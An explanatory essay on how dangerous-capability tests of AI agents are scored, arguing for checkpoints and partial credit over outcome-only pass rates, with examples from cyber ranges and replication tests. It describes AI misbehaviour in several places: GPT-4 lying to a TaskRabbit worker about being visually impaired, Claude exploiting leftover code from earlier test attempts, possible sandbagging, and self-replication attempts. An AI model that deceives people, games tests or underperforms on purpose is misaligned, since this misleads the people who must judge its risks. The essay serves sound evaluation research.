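# Dangerous capabilities shown in failed attempts: why outcome scores miss them and how to record them

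## How dangerous capability tests are run and scored

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or coaching a novice through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models, often before release. Many of the tests now involve agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to reach a goal. Evaluators usually score an agent by whether it reached the goal, so two very different attempts can both score zero.

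An evaluator who counts only finished attacks gives the same score to an agent that refuses at the outset and one that stops just short of the end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has recorded both. It ran Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 against a simulated network named "Doing Life", where the full attack takes 23 steps. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, no attempt finished, but the best reached step 22, further than any earlier model. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers an older set of hacking exercises, in which one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts.

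### What the tests are for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of this kind. They argue that governments and outside experts need evidence from these tests to avoid too much or too little caution, and that it gives time to prepare safeguards before a capability arrives. Companies' safety policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also rely on such tests.

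Developers often want to make a rule-out claim, which uses test results to argue that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. Anthropic made one about Claude Opus 5. Its policy has a threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross this threshold, partly because other evidence suggested that another model, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger in this field. Anthropic made no such claim for the lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, and treats Opus 5 as having that capability.

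If a model scores low on a test that is easier than the real task, it probably cannot do the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example. Science undergraduates score 60% on a developer's multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer states in advance that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence against expert-level skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more will count as only some evidence that the skill is present, and will call for further tests. A low score on a test as hard as the real work, or harder, would not support the same conclusion.

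*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a fuller version of this reasoning, called an "inability argument". First, a red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could bring about an unacceptable outcome. The red team then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out the listed strategies either. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training to pass them. The argument still assumes that the extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability later while in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people and systems it imitates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies a similar argument to hacking and adds that the developer must explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model cannot do the proxy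 task.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a common premise of safety arguments based on these tests, that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in tests likely cannot cause harm with it. Not everyone accepts that tests can support this conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers wrote a deliberate counter-argument that the tests were narrow, that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model, and that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes release when nobody inspects the model's internals. The last point draws on experience in other safety-critical industries and, if correct,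 applies to every claim that rules out a capability from scores alone.

### The parts of a test

Evaluators first choose an exact version of the model, because results can differ between versions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the same model) finished it in 6 of 10. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the released product.

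A scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop makes the model an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The model produces text, often with a chain of reasoning, that revises a plan or calls a tool. The tool's result, or an error message, goes back to the model as input for the next step. This repeats for anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, until the agent submits an answer or a stop condition ends the run.

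The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as files, programs and other machines. Evaluators usually keep it apart from the outside world, and each attempt should start from a clean copy so the agent can't use traces of earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the recorded code changes from previous attempts.

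Every run also has a limit, which evaluators may set in hours, turns of the loop, or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). An agent that reaches the limit before finishing fails, even if it was still making progress. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and expects that higher limits would improve the results.

The success condition is what must be true when the test ends. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight. A grader then checks the condition. The grader can be code, another language model, or a person, and some tests combine them. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working break-ins, the agent must retrieve a secret, and a language model then judges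 whether the agent used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model as the one being tested.

Each run leaves a transcript, the full log of instructions, model messages, tool calls and their results. AISI's older study covered 71 tasks and agents built on nine models, and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

All these choices affect how much of a model's ability the test brings out. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Elicitation tries to close the gap between them. Sometimes this only means telling the agent to continue. In ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for stages in attacking a browser component, Anthropic had the software prompt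 Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success, and the average rose from 9.62 flags to 10.14. Other methods take more work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tool integration, helpful-only variants and extended thinking among the elicitation details in one developer's biological tests. Readers who don't know what the evaluators tried can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to weak elicitation.

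### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Hacking tests supply much of the evidence on failed attempts. In one of their two main forms, the capture-the-flag task, the agent must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The flag might be behind a faulty login page or inside a program that the agent has to take apart. An agent that submits the flag has, in principle, broken into the system. ExploitGym generates a new secret string so that an agent can't recite one it saw in training. AISI's 71 tasks ranged from trivial to expert level.

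AISI points out that even the expert tasks test particular skills in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across several machines. In AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the agent must find and link a series of weaknesses to reach a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. "Doing Life" resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences, including anti-virus software on every machine.

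AISI gives the agent a starting point and an objective, so the agent does not have to choose a victim or find its own way in. The ranges record detections, but no defenders respond to them.

### Outcome scores and why evaluators use them

An outcome score depends only on whether the final result met the success condition. A single attempt scores one if it did and zero if it didn't. The pass rate is the share of attempts that met the condition, so three successful attacks in ten attempts give a pass rate of 30%.

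Evaluators can also calculate other figures from the same pass-or-fail scores. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 0.3 and ten attempts, the first figure is about 97% and the second is close to zero. Anthropic recommends the first measure where one success is enough and the second for products that must work every time. The first measure suits an attacker who can try again without penalty. If *p* is zero, both figures are zero, and no calculation based only on outcomes can distinguish an agent that refused from one that nearly finished.

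There are good reasons to score by outcome. Once the test exists, a program can instantly check whether the agent produced the flag, the string that marks success. The check costs almost nothing and gives the same result each time. Reading a novel-length transcript takes hours, and two readers may disagree about it. Pass rates also make models easy to compare, because AISI can run the same tasks on several models and put the results on one chart. A developer who dislikes the result can dispute the task, but not whether the agent produced the flag.

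Scoring outcomes is also fairer to the agent. Anthropic found that checking for particular steps in a particular order makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took. This is sensible for ordinary coding tasks, where any route to a working program will usually do. It suits danger tests less well, because the agent's steps may reveal what the evaluator wants to know.

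Kirgis and colleagues grant that outcome-only scoring is "simple, scalable, and appears objective", but argue that it makes benchmarks unreliable because it discards the actions and reasoning behind each result. AISI is less critical and still reports average pass rates, which it calls useful, but it warns that they show how often failures happen without showing why.

### Capability and propensity

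Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capability, which is what a system is able to do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose. They argue that capabilities alone cannot explain or predict behaviour. Evaluation has nonetheless concentrated on capability, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). An exception is *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of propensities in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, where a model copies or deploys itself without human oversight.

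One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 shows why propensity and capability need separate measurements. The released model refused to run a political or social influence campaign without human help. That refusal was evidence of its propensity, but it did not show whether the model could run such a campaign. The helpful-only version, which did not hold back in the same way, gave evidence of capability: it still fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require. McCaslin and colleagues raise the same worry about companies that report results only with safeguards in place, because the model may look less dangerous than it will once somebody finds a way around them.

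Capability results can also be mistaken for evidence of propensity. AISI instructed Claude Mythos Preview to attack its ranges and gave it network access to do so. The results are evidence of what the model can do when instructed, but they don't show whether it would attack anything unasked.

### The cost of a misleading zero

Product benchmarks that score only outcomes also miss partial success. Anthropic describes a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This agent is better than one that fails at once, and Anthropic advises developers to give it partial credit for the work it completed. Without partial credit, the benchmark understates how useful the agent is. The harm is modest, and developers have a strong incentive to discover the mistake because a low score is bad news for them. Anthropic tells developers that when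 a capable model scores 0% over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability test, so it has less incentive to investigate why the score is low. A score of zero may result from a broken task, a refusal, a small budget or an attack that stalled near the end, yet in each case it can be used as evidence that the model lacks the capability. The developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

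## What a failed attempt can and cannot show about an agent's abilities

A developer who treats a score of zero as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability is relying on three premises:

1. The agent tried to do the task.
2. It failed.
3. An agent with the dangerous skill would have succeeded.

The developer's conclusion that the agent lacks the skill follows if three premises are true: the agent failed, it tried to succeed, and the skill would have been enough for it to succeed. The score establishes only the first premise, so the other two need separate evidence.

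### How the inference goes wrong

Many tasks need several skills, and an agent can have the dangerous one and still fail because it lacks another. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how outside experts tested the language model GPT-4 on phishing, where an attacker tricks people with fake messages. GPT-4 struggled with factual work such as listing targets, but it wrote realistic messages when it had background knowledge about a target. An agent built on GPT-4 could therefore fail a complete phishing task because it found nobody to write to, and the failure would not show that it was unable to write a convincing message.

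Other failures are not caused by a lack of skill. The agent may have refused to try, or it may have run out of time or had a broken tool, in which case a skilled agent would have failed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how, but not the specific ability, because she can't serve where she is. A rule-out claim is about general ability, since the model's future users may give it the time or working tools it lacked in the test.

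An agent can fail at its task and still do something else that is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to copy itself to a new server. The agent fails, but along the way it persuades a stranger to hand over a password. Even if the agent is unable to copy itself, it doesn't follow that it did nothing dangerous.

### Missed putts and lucky rolls

Even when a task needs only one skill, the agent is willing and the tools work, a single failure does not prove inability. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic example in a footnote to *Ifs and Cans* (1956). He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, even though he tried and missed.

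Austin was arguing against the theory that "I can do X" means "I shall succeed in doing X if I try". On that theory, the miss proves that the golfer couldn't hole the putt. Austin considered the reply that something must have caused the miss and made the golfer unable to succeed. He answered that this reply depends on a modern belief that everything has an explanation, whereas the ordinary word "can" allows for abilities that sometimes fail for no reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory can say that the golfer lacked the specific ability at that moment but kept the general one. This dispute hardly matters for safety testing, because both sides can agree that the golfer is still good at short putts.

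An AI agent can fail at a task it is able to do. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack and failed in the other 7. If AISI had stopped after one attempt, it would probably have recorded a failure.

A failure is stronger evidence that an agent lacks a skill if skilled agents usually succeed at the task. Suppose an evaluator initially gives an agent a 50% chance of having the skill, and agents without it never succeed. If a skilled agent succeeds nine times in ten, one failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If a skilled agent succeeds only three times in ten, one failure lowers it to about 41%, and it takes ten failures to reach about 3%. The ten-failure figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the same missing tool causes all ten, the last nine add almost no evidence about the skill.

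This does not mean that an agent that fails probably has the ability. We believe the golfer because he has holed many short putts before. Austin discusses Nowell-Smith's test for the claim that a man who read *Persuasion* last night could have read *Emma* instead. The test requires us to show that he had managed similar tasks often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him from reading *Emma*, such as not having a copy in the house. If an agent has never done anything similar, its failure leaves open whether it has the ability.

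Successes can mislead as well. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had what the philosopher Mele calls a simple ability to roll it, but not an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. The philosopher Jaster defines an ability as success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the person intends to act. On her view, a single success or failure shows little about whether someone has an ability, and much of the disagreement will be about which situations are relevant.

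### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this philosophy to language models. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries". More exactly, under some set of background conditions, such as prompts and settings, the model must reliably succeed whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task. They put "tries" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model has intentions.

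They propose a test for whether a model is trying. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will fail the test. Its correct answer was a coincidence and is no evidence that it can add.

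On this account, it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. An evaluator can show that the model has the capability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, but to show that the model lacks it, the evaluator has to argue that no set of conditions would work, after trying only some of them. Harding and Sharadin would also discard runs in which the model did not try, which an outcome score counts as failures. They suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try.

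They add that the required reliability depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

This account is difficult to apply directly to agents. Harding and Sharadin developed their test for models that take in and produce text, and left systems with language models as components to future work. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and an evaluator can't easily vary each one to see what the agent was aiming at. Evaluators need a simpler standard they can apply to a transcript.

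### What counts as a demonstration

An agent demonstrates a dangerous capability when it carries out the hazardous step itself, in a setting that resembles the real one closely enough, and nobody has supplied the answer. This definition covers only the step, so an agent can meet it even in a run that fails. The last two requirements resemble ones in Harding and Sharadin, who call a test "ecologically valid" if it is similar enough to the way the ability will come up in use, and who rule out conditions in which the model succeeds only by repeating what the user put in the prompt.

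An agent that describes a plan but does not carry it out has not shown that it can do what it planned. GPT-4 could explain some of the weaknesses in a piece of source code if the code was short enough, but it performed poorly at building working exploits for them. When the danger is that a person will follow the model's advice, however, giving the advice is the hazardous step. In tests on weapons, OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4 shortened their research compared with search engines, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. Many of its answers were still too vague to use, especially when the red teamers asked for multi-step instructions.

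A lucky guess does not demonstrate an ability. If an agent types a random four-digit code and a door opens, which happens once in 10,000 tries, the agent succeeded by chance. The evaluator can check for this by changing the code and running the test again. An agent that starts with the codes people most often choose, or works through all 10,000, is not relying on luck in the same way, because its method will work again if the lock allows enough tries.

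When an agent had a hint, what it demonstrated depends on what the hint contained. If the evaluator told the agent where a flaw was, the agent may have shown that it can exploit the flaw, but not that it can find it. If the evaluator only corrected the format of a command, the agent may have shown both. Reports do not always separate these cases. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests of whether a model could replicate and adapt on its own, including simplified tasks that offered hints or covered only part of the problem. The model scored 0% over 100 trials but completed "some substeps". OpenAI does not name the substeps or say whether the model had hints for them, so a reader can't tell what the model demonstrated.

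An agent that breaks into a deliberately weak machine, such as one with an old, well-known flaw, has shown that it can break into machines like that one. Philosophers call an ability local if a person can use it only in a narrow range of circumstances. For example, a tennis player might be able to serve only on a good court with almost no wind. Whether a local ability is dangerous depends on how many real targets fall within that range. Breaking into the weak machine could be good evidence that the agent can attack a small firm that never updates its software, but no evidence that it could do the same to a bank.

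### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA test

A test of GPT-4 before its release shows how much these details matter. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

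ARC's preliminary finding was that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that a reliable judgement would require ARC to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version. Harding and Sharadin explain that fine-tuning matters because, if a little extra training is enough to make a model succeed, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

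OpenAI illustrated the test with a short example. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is one and make up an excuse, and it replies that it has a vision impairment. The worker then provides the results. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 had thought of hiring a person and got past the CAPTCHA.

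Neither is true, according to *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account by ARC Evals, the group that ran the test. In the prompt, ARC Evals told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. ARC Evals also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and sent back the contents of each page as text. The researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

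GPT-4 wrote a job description offering $20, chose a worker and sent the details for the new account, which the worker created. When the model tried to log in, the site showed another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. The researcher deleted this idea and wrote instead that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and entered the answer.

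The site responded with another CAPTCHA. When the model returned with this one, the worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model gave its excuse. The worker solved the puzzle, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting the solution, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired, plausibly because a human was operating the browser. The researcher did not want to bother the worker again and ended the run before GPT-4 had logged in.

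The run did not show that GPT-4 would think of hiring a person, because that idea came from the prompt. It also did not show that the model could work out how to get past the login page, because the researcher supplied the solution. The researcher's help with the browser matters less, because the researcher stood in for a tool that ARC Evals had not yet built and did not decide what the model wrote.

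The lie is the strongest evidence of a dangerous capability in the run. GPT-4 made up the excuse itself, in a conversation with a real worker, and ARC Evals reports no hint at that point. However, the fake name in the prompt may have encouraged the model to pose as a person, and ARC Evals has withheld the exact wording of its prompts. The worker's next answer also shows a willingness to keep helping, but not necessarily belief in the excuse. With those reservations, GPT-4 showed that it could invent a plausible excuse when a person asked whether it was a machine. A model can do this and still be ineffective at replicating itself.

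One lie in one staged test is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would lie in ordinary use. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*. They mostly leave out highly staged tests of whether a system will manipulate people, preferring cases that came up while researchers were working on something else. This makes sense for studying propensity. Staging matters less for evidence of capability, as long as it didn't supply the step in question.

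ARC Evals researchers deliberately helped the model when it was stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore capabilities just out of reach. In their later study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), humans intervened only to get past refusals. This stricter rule shows more clearly what an agent can do alone, but it can also hide other abilities. GPT-4 might well have got no further than the login page under this rule, in which case the worker would have had no reason to ask the question and the researchers would not have seen GPT-4 lie.

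### The objection that only completed attacks do harm

Kirgis and colleagues, who name the problem of dangerous capabilities in failed runs, argue that some threats never appear in outcomes. They are answering a version of the objection that only completed attacks hurt anyone, so an agent's partial progress may interest researchers but is harmless to everyone else. The objection would cover GPT-4, which did not replicate itself or even log in.

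The objection may be right about the test itself, although some attempts do damage before they fail. But evaluators run tests to predict what will happen in other settings, where a person may supply the missing step. Harding and Sharadin point out that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might still be able to create malware by using it. OpenAI's testers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. One tester used it to draft targeted emails to a company's employees as part of an ordinary phishing workflow, even though the model was poor at finding targets for itself. A test that gave GPT-4 the whole job and scored only the outcome could have missed both abilities.

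The strength of this reply depends on which step is missing. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes information as only one "ingredient" of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get because of export controls and licensing. A model that provides only the information leaves the attacker with much of the hard work. In the CAPTCHA test, by contrast, the agent needed only two short sentences from a researcher to continue, and almost any user could have written them.

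## Counting the steps completed before an agent fails

To judge how much help an agent would need to finish a task, an evaluator has to know how far it got and which step stopped it, but a score of zero shows neither. Evaluators can find out by dividing the task into checkpoints, which are observable intermediate steps, defined in advance, that a run either reaches or does not. (Saved model states are also called checkpoints, but they are unrelated.) Partial credit means points for the checkpoints reached in an unfinished run.

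### Checkpoints and partial credit

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The tests included ExploitBench, the benchmark that awards points by stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached the top stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks. It would have scored zero if only that stage counted, but with partial credit it scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, an earlier model, at 24%. The strongest models reached the top stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, so Kimi K3 still scored below them with partial credit.

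Checkpoints work best when they describe a result and leave the method to the agent. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) presents DeepRed, a hacking benchmark whose checkpoints include identifying a service, recovering credentials and gaining initial access. The agent may use any tool. This partly answers Anthropic's objection that tests become brittle when they check for particular steps, because an agent that recovers a password in an unexpected way still gets the point. However, an agent that finds a route requiring no password would miss that point.

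Cybench, an earlier benchmark of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, already divided its tasks into subtasks. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the subtasks allow more detailed scoring and also guide the agent. These two uses are easy to confuse when reading a result. Subtasks given as guidance are hints, because without them the agent has to work out the order of the attack itself.

AISI hides the list of steps from the agents in "The Last Ones", the 32-step task on a simulated corporate network. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI told the agents whether they had completed the whole task but gave them no feedback on partial progress.

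### The arithmetic of an attack chain

In an attack chain, each step must succeed before the agent can try the next. Suppose a chain has *n* steps, the agent passes each one with probability *p* whatever happened before, and the run stops at the first failure. The agent finishes only if it passes all *n* steps, which has probability *p*^*n*. Its chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p*^*k*. The mean number of steps completed is the sum of these chances for every *k* from 1 to *n*:

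*p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n* = *p*(1 − *p*^*n*) / (1 − *p*)

For a chain of 32 steps, the formulas give these results:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing | Mean steps completed | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | under 0.1% |

An agent that passes 90% of steps is quite skilled, yet it will probably fail all ten of its attempts. In the table, reducing the failure rate on each step from 10% to 2% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 52%.

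Step counts can show progress before any agent finishes the task. An agent that passes each step with probability 0.80 completes 4 steps on average and finishes fewer than one run in a thousand. At 0.90, the average rises to 8.7 steps, but ten attempts by each agent would most likely produce no finishes. An evaluator who tracked only finishes would then see no difference between the two agents, and might be surprised by the next model.

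The mean can mislead too. An agent that passes every step with probability 0.953 completes about 16 steps on average and finishes 21% of its runs. An agent that always passes the first 16 steps and always fails the next also averages 16 steps, but finishes none of its runs.

Help from a person would affect these two agents very differently. If somebody does one step for the first agent, its chance of finishing rises only from about 21% to 22%, because it can still fail at any of the other 31. For the second agent, the same help removes the only obstacle anyone has observed. It might then finish every time or stop again at the next step, because it has never tried anything after step 17. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator needs the stopping point of each run as well as the average.

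A bottleneck step is one that is much harder for the agent than the others, and its position can greatly change the mean number of steps completed. Suppose an agent passes 31 of the 32 steps with probability 0.98 each and the remaining one with probability 0.10. It finishes about 5% of its runs wherever the hard step comes, but it completes 2.4 steps on average if that step is first and 22.9 if it is last. Readers who saw only these averages would probably think the second came from a far more capable agent. Raising the probability of passing the hard step from 0.10 to 0.90 increases the agent's chance of finishing to 48%, while making it perfect at all the other steps increases that chance only to 10%.

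Real runs don't follow the formula exactly. The steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that misunderstands the network early may do badly at many later steps for the same reason. An agent can also retry a step until it gives up or runs out of tokens, so *p* has to be its chance of getting past the step before then. The order isn't completely fixed either. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps of "The Last Ones" as checkpoints in a "largely" sequential path.

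### Results on "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is a test on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. Until April 2026 no model had finished it, so every model had the same outcome score, even though they completed different numbers of steps. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview then averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

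Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completion rates were 6 and 7 in 10.

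We can use the formula to check whether the agents were equally likely to fail at every step. The last column below shows how often each model would finish if that were true, given its average.

| Model | Mean steps completed | Finished | Expected finish rate if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |

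All three models finished less often than the formula predicts. Ten attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion from any one row. An agent with a 46% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and one with a 21% chance would finish none about 9% of the time. But all three models fell short, as one would expect if some of the later steps were harder or if long runs tended to reach the token limit. Opus 4.6 looks somewhat more like the agent that always stops at the same place than the one that fails at random, but its average alone isn't enough to tell.

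The token limit matters on this range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, every model tested would have scored zero, and AISI could have compared them only by step count. A full run of 100 million tokens is not especially expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

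A budget of 100 million tokens was too small to find every model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the step counts of five models were still rising when the runs ended. They treated a model as having levelled off if its recent growth was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three models were still improving, so their averages are lower bounds. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seemed unable to get further, while the newer version of Mythos Preview was already near the maximum, though it did not complete every step in every run. More tokens alone would probably not have turned many of Mythos Preview's remaining failures into successes.

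The range is also easier than a well-defended network, because it has no active defenders and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concludes from Mythos Preview's results that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against good defences. Even a small chance of being caught at each step adds up over a long chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders had a 2% chance of catching the attacker at each step and ended the attack whenever they did. An agent that would otherwise finish 60% of its runs would then finish only about 31%. Real defenders would catch some steps far more often than others.

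### GLM-5.2's stall and the first failure on "Cooling Tower"

An evaluator who knows where a run stopped still has to find out why. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. It reached step 7 of "The Last Ones" with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI points out that such a trajectory doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and carry out a long task.

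AISI also tested the models on separate, narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level. On the range, it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. If GLM-5.2 has much the same individual skills as Opus 4.6 but gets less far when it has to combine them, weaker planning is a plausible reason it stalled. This evidence is thin, because the narrow tasks may not include the particular skill needed at step 12, and AISI gives the comparison on ranges less weight since it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

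The reason for a stall affects what a developer should conclude from it. If the model lacks one skill, a person or another program might supply it, and the model could continue. A model that loses track of a long plan would need somebody to keep directing it. AISI could test which explanation fits GLM-5.2 by starting it on a network where step 12 was already complete. If it then completed many more steps, a missing skill would be the better explanation.

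A stall can leave the most important question unanswered. On "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial control system, that question is whether a model can attack industrial equipment. The range has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview failed to complete it when AISI first tested the model in April. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the failure did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial controls.

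In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows how risky it would have been to use the April version's failure in a rule-out claim about industrial systems, because that version never had a chance to try the industrial steps. The result does not prove that the April version could have completed them, since the newer version was generally stronger. An evaluator should mark such steps as "not reached", not "failed".

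The same results show why step counts from different ranges should not be compared directly. If the newer version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to pass every step within a range, finishing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts would imply that it passed each step about 98% of the time. Finishing "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 would imply only about 84%. The difference presumably arises because the designers divided "The Last Ones" into 32 steps and "Cooling Tower" into seven larger or harder ones, not because the model became that much less reliable. Three steps on "Cooling Tower" may therefore be a greater achievement than ten on "The Last Ones".

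Evaluators can learn about the later parts of a chain by testing them separately. AISI did this for self-replication with RepliBench, a benchmark it published in spring 2025 to detect emerging self-replication abilities. RepliBench tests component skills, so a model that is bad at one can still attempt the others, whereas ARC gave GPT-4 the whole task and the run ended at a login page. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly tests simplified forms of self-replication and "precursors", the skills a model would need before it had the hazardous capability.

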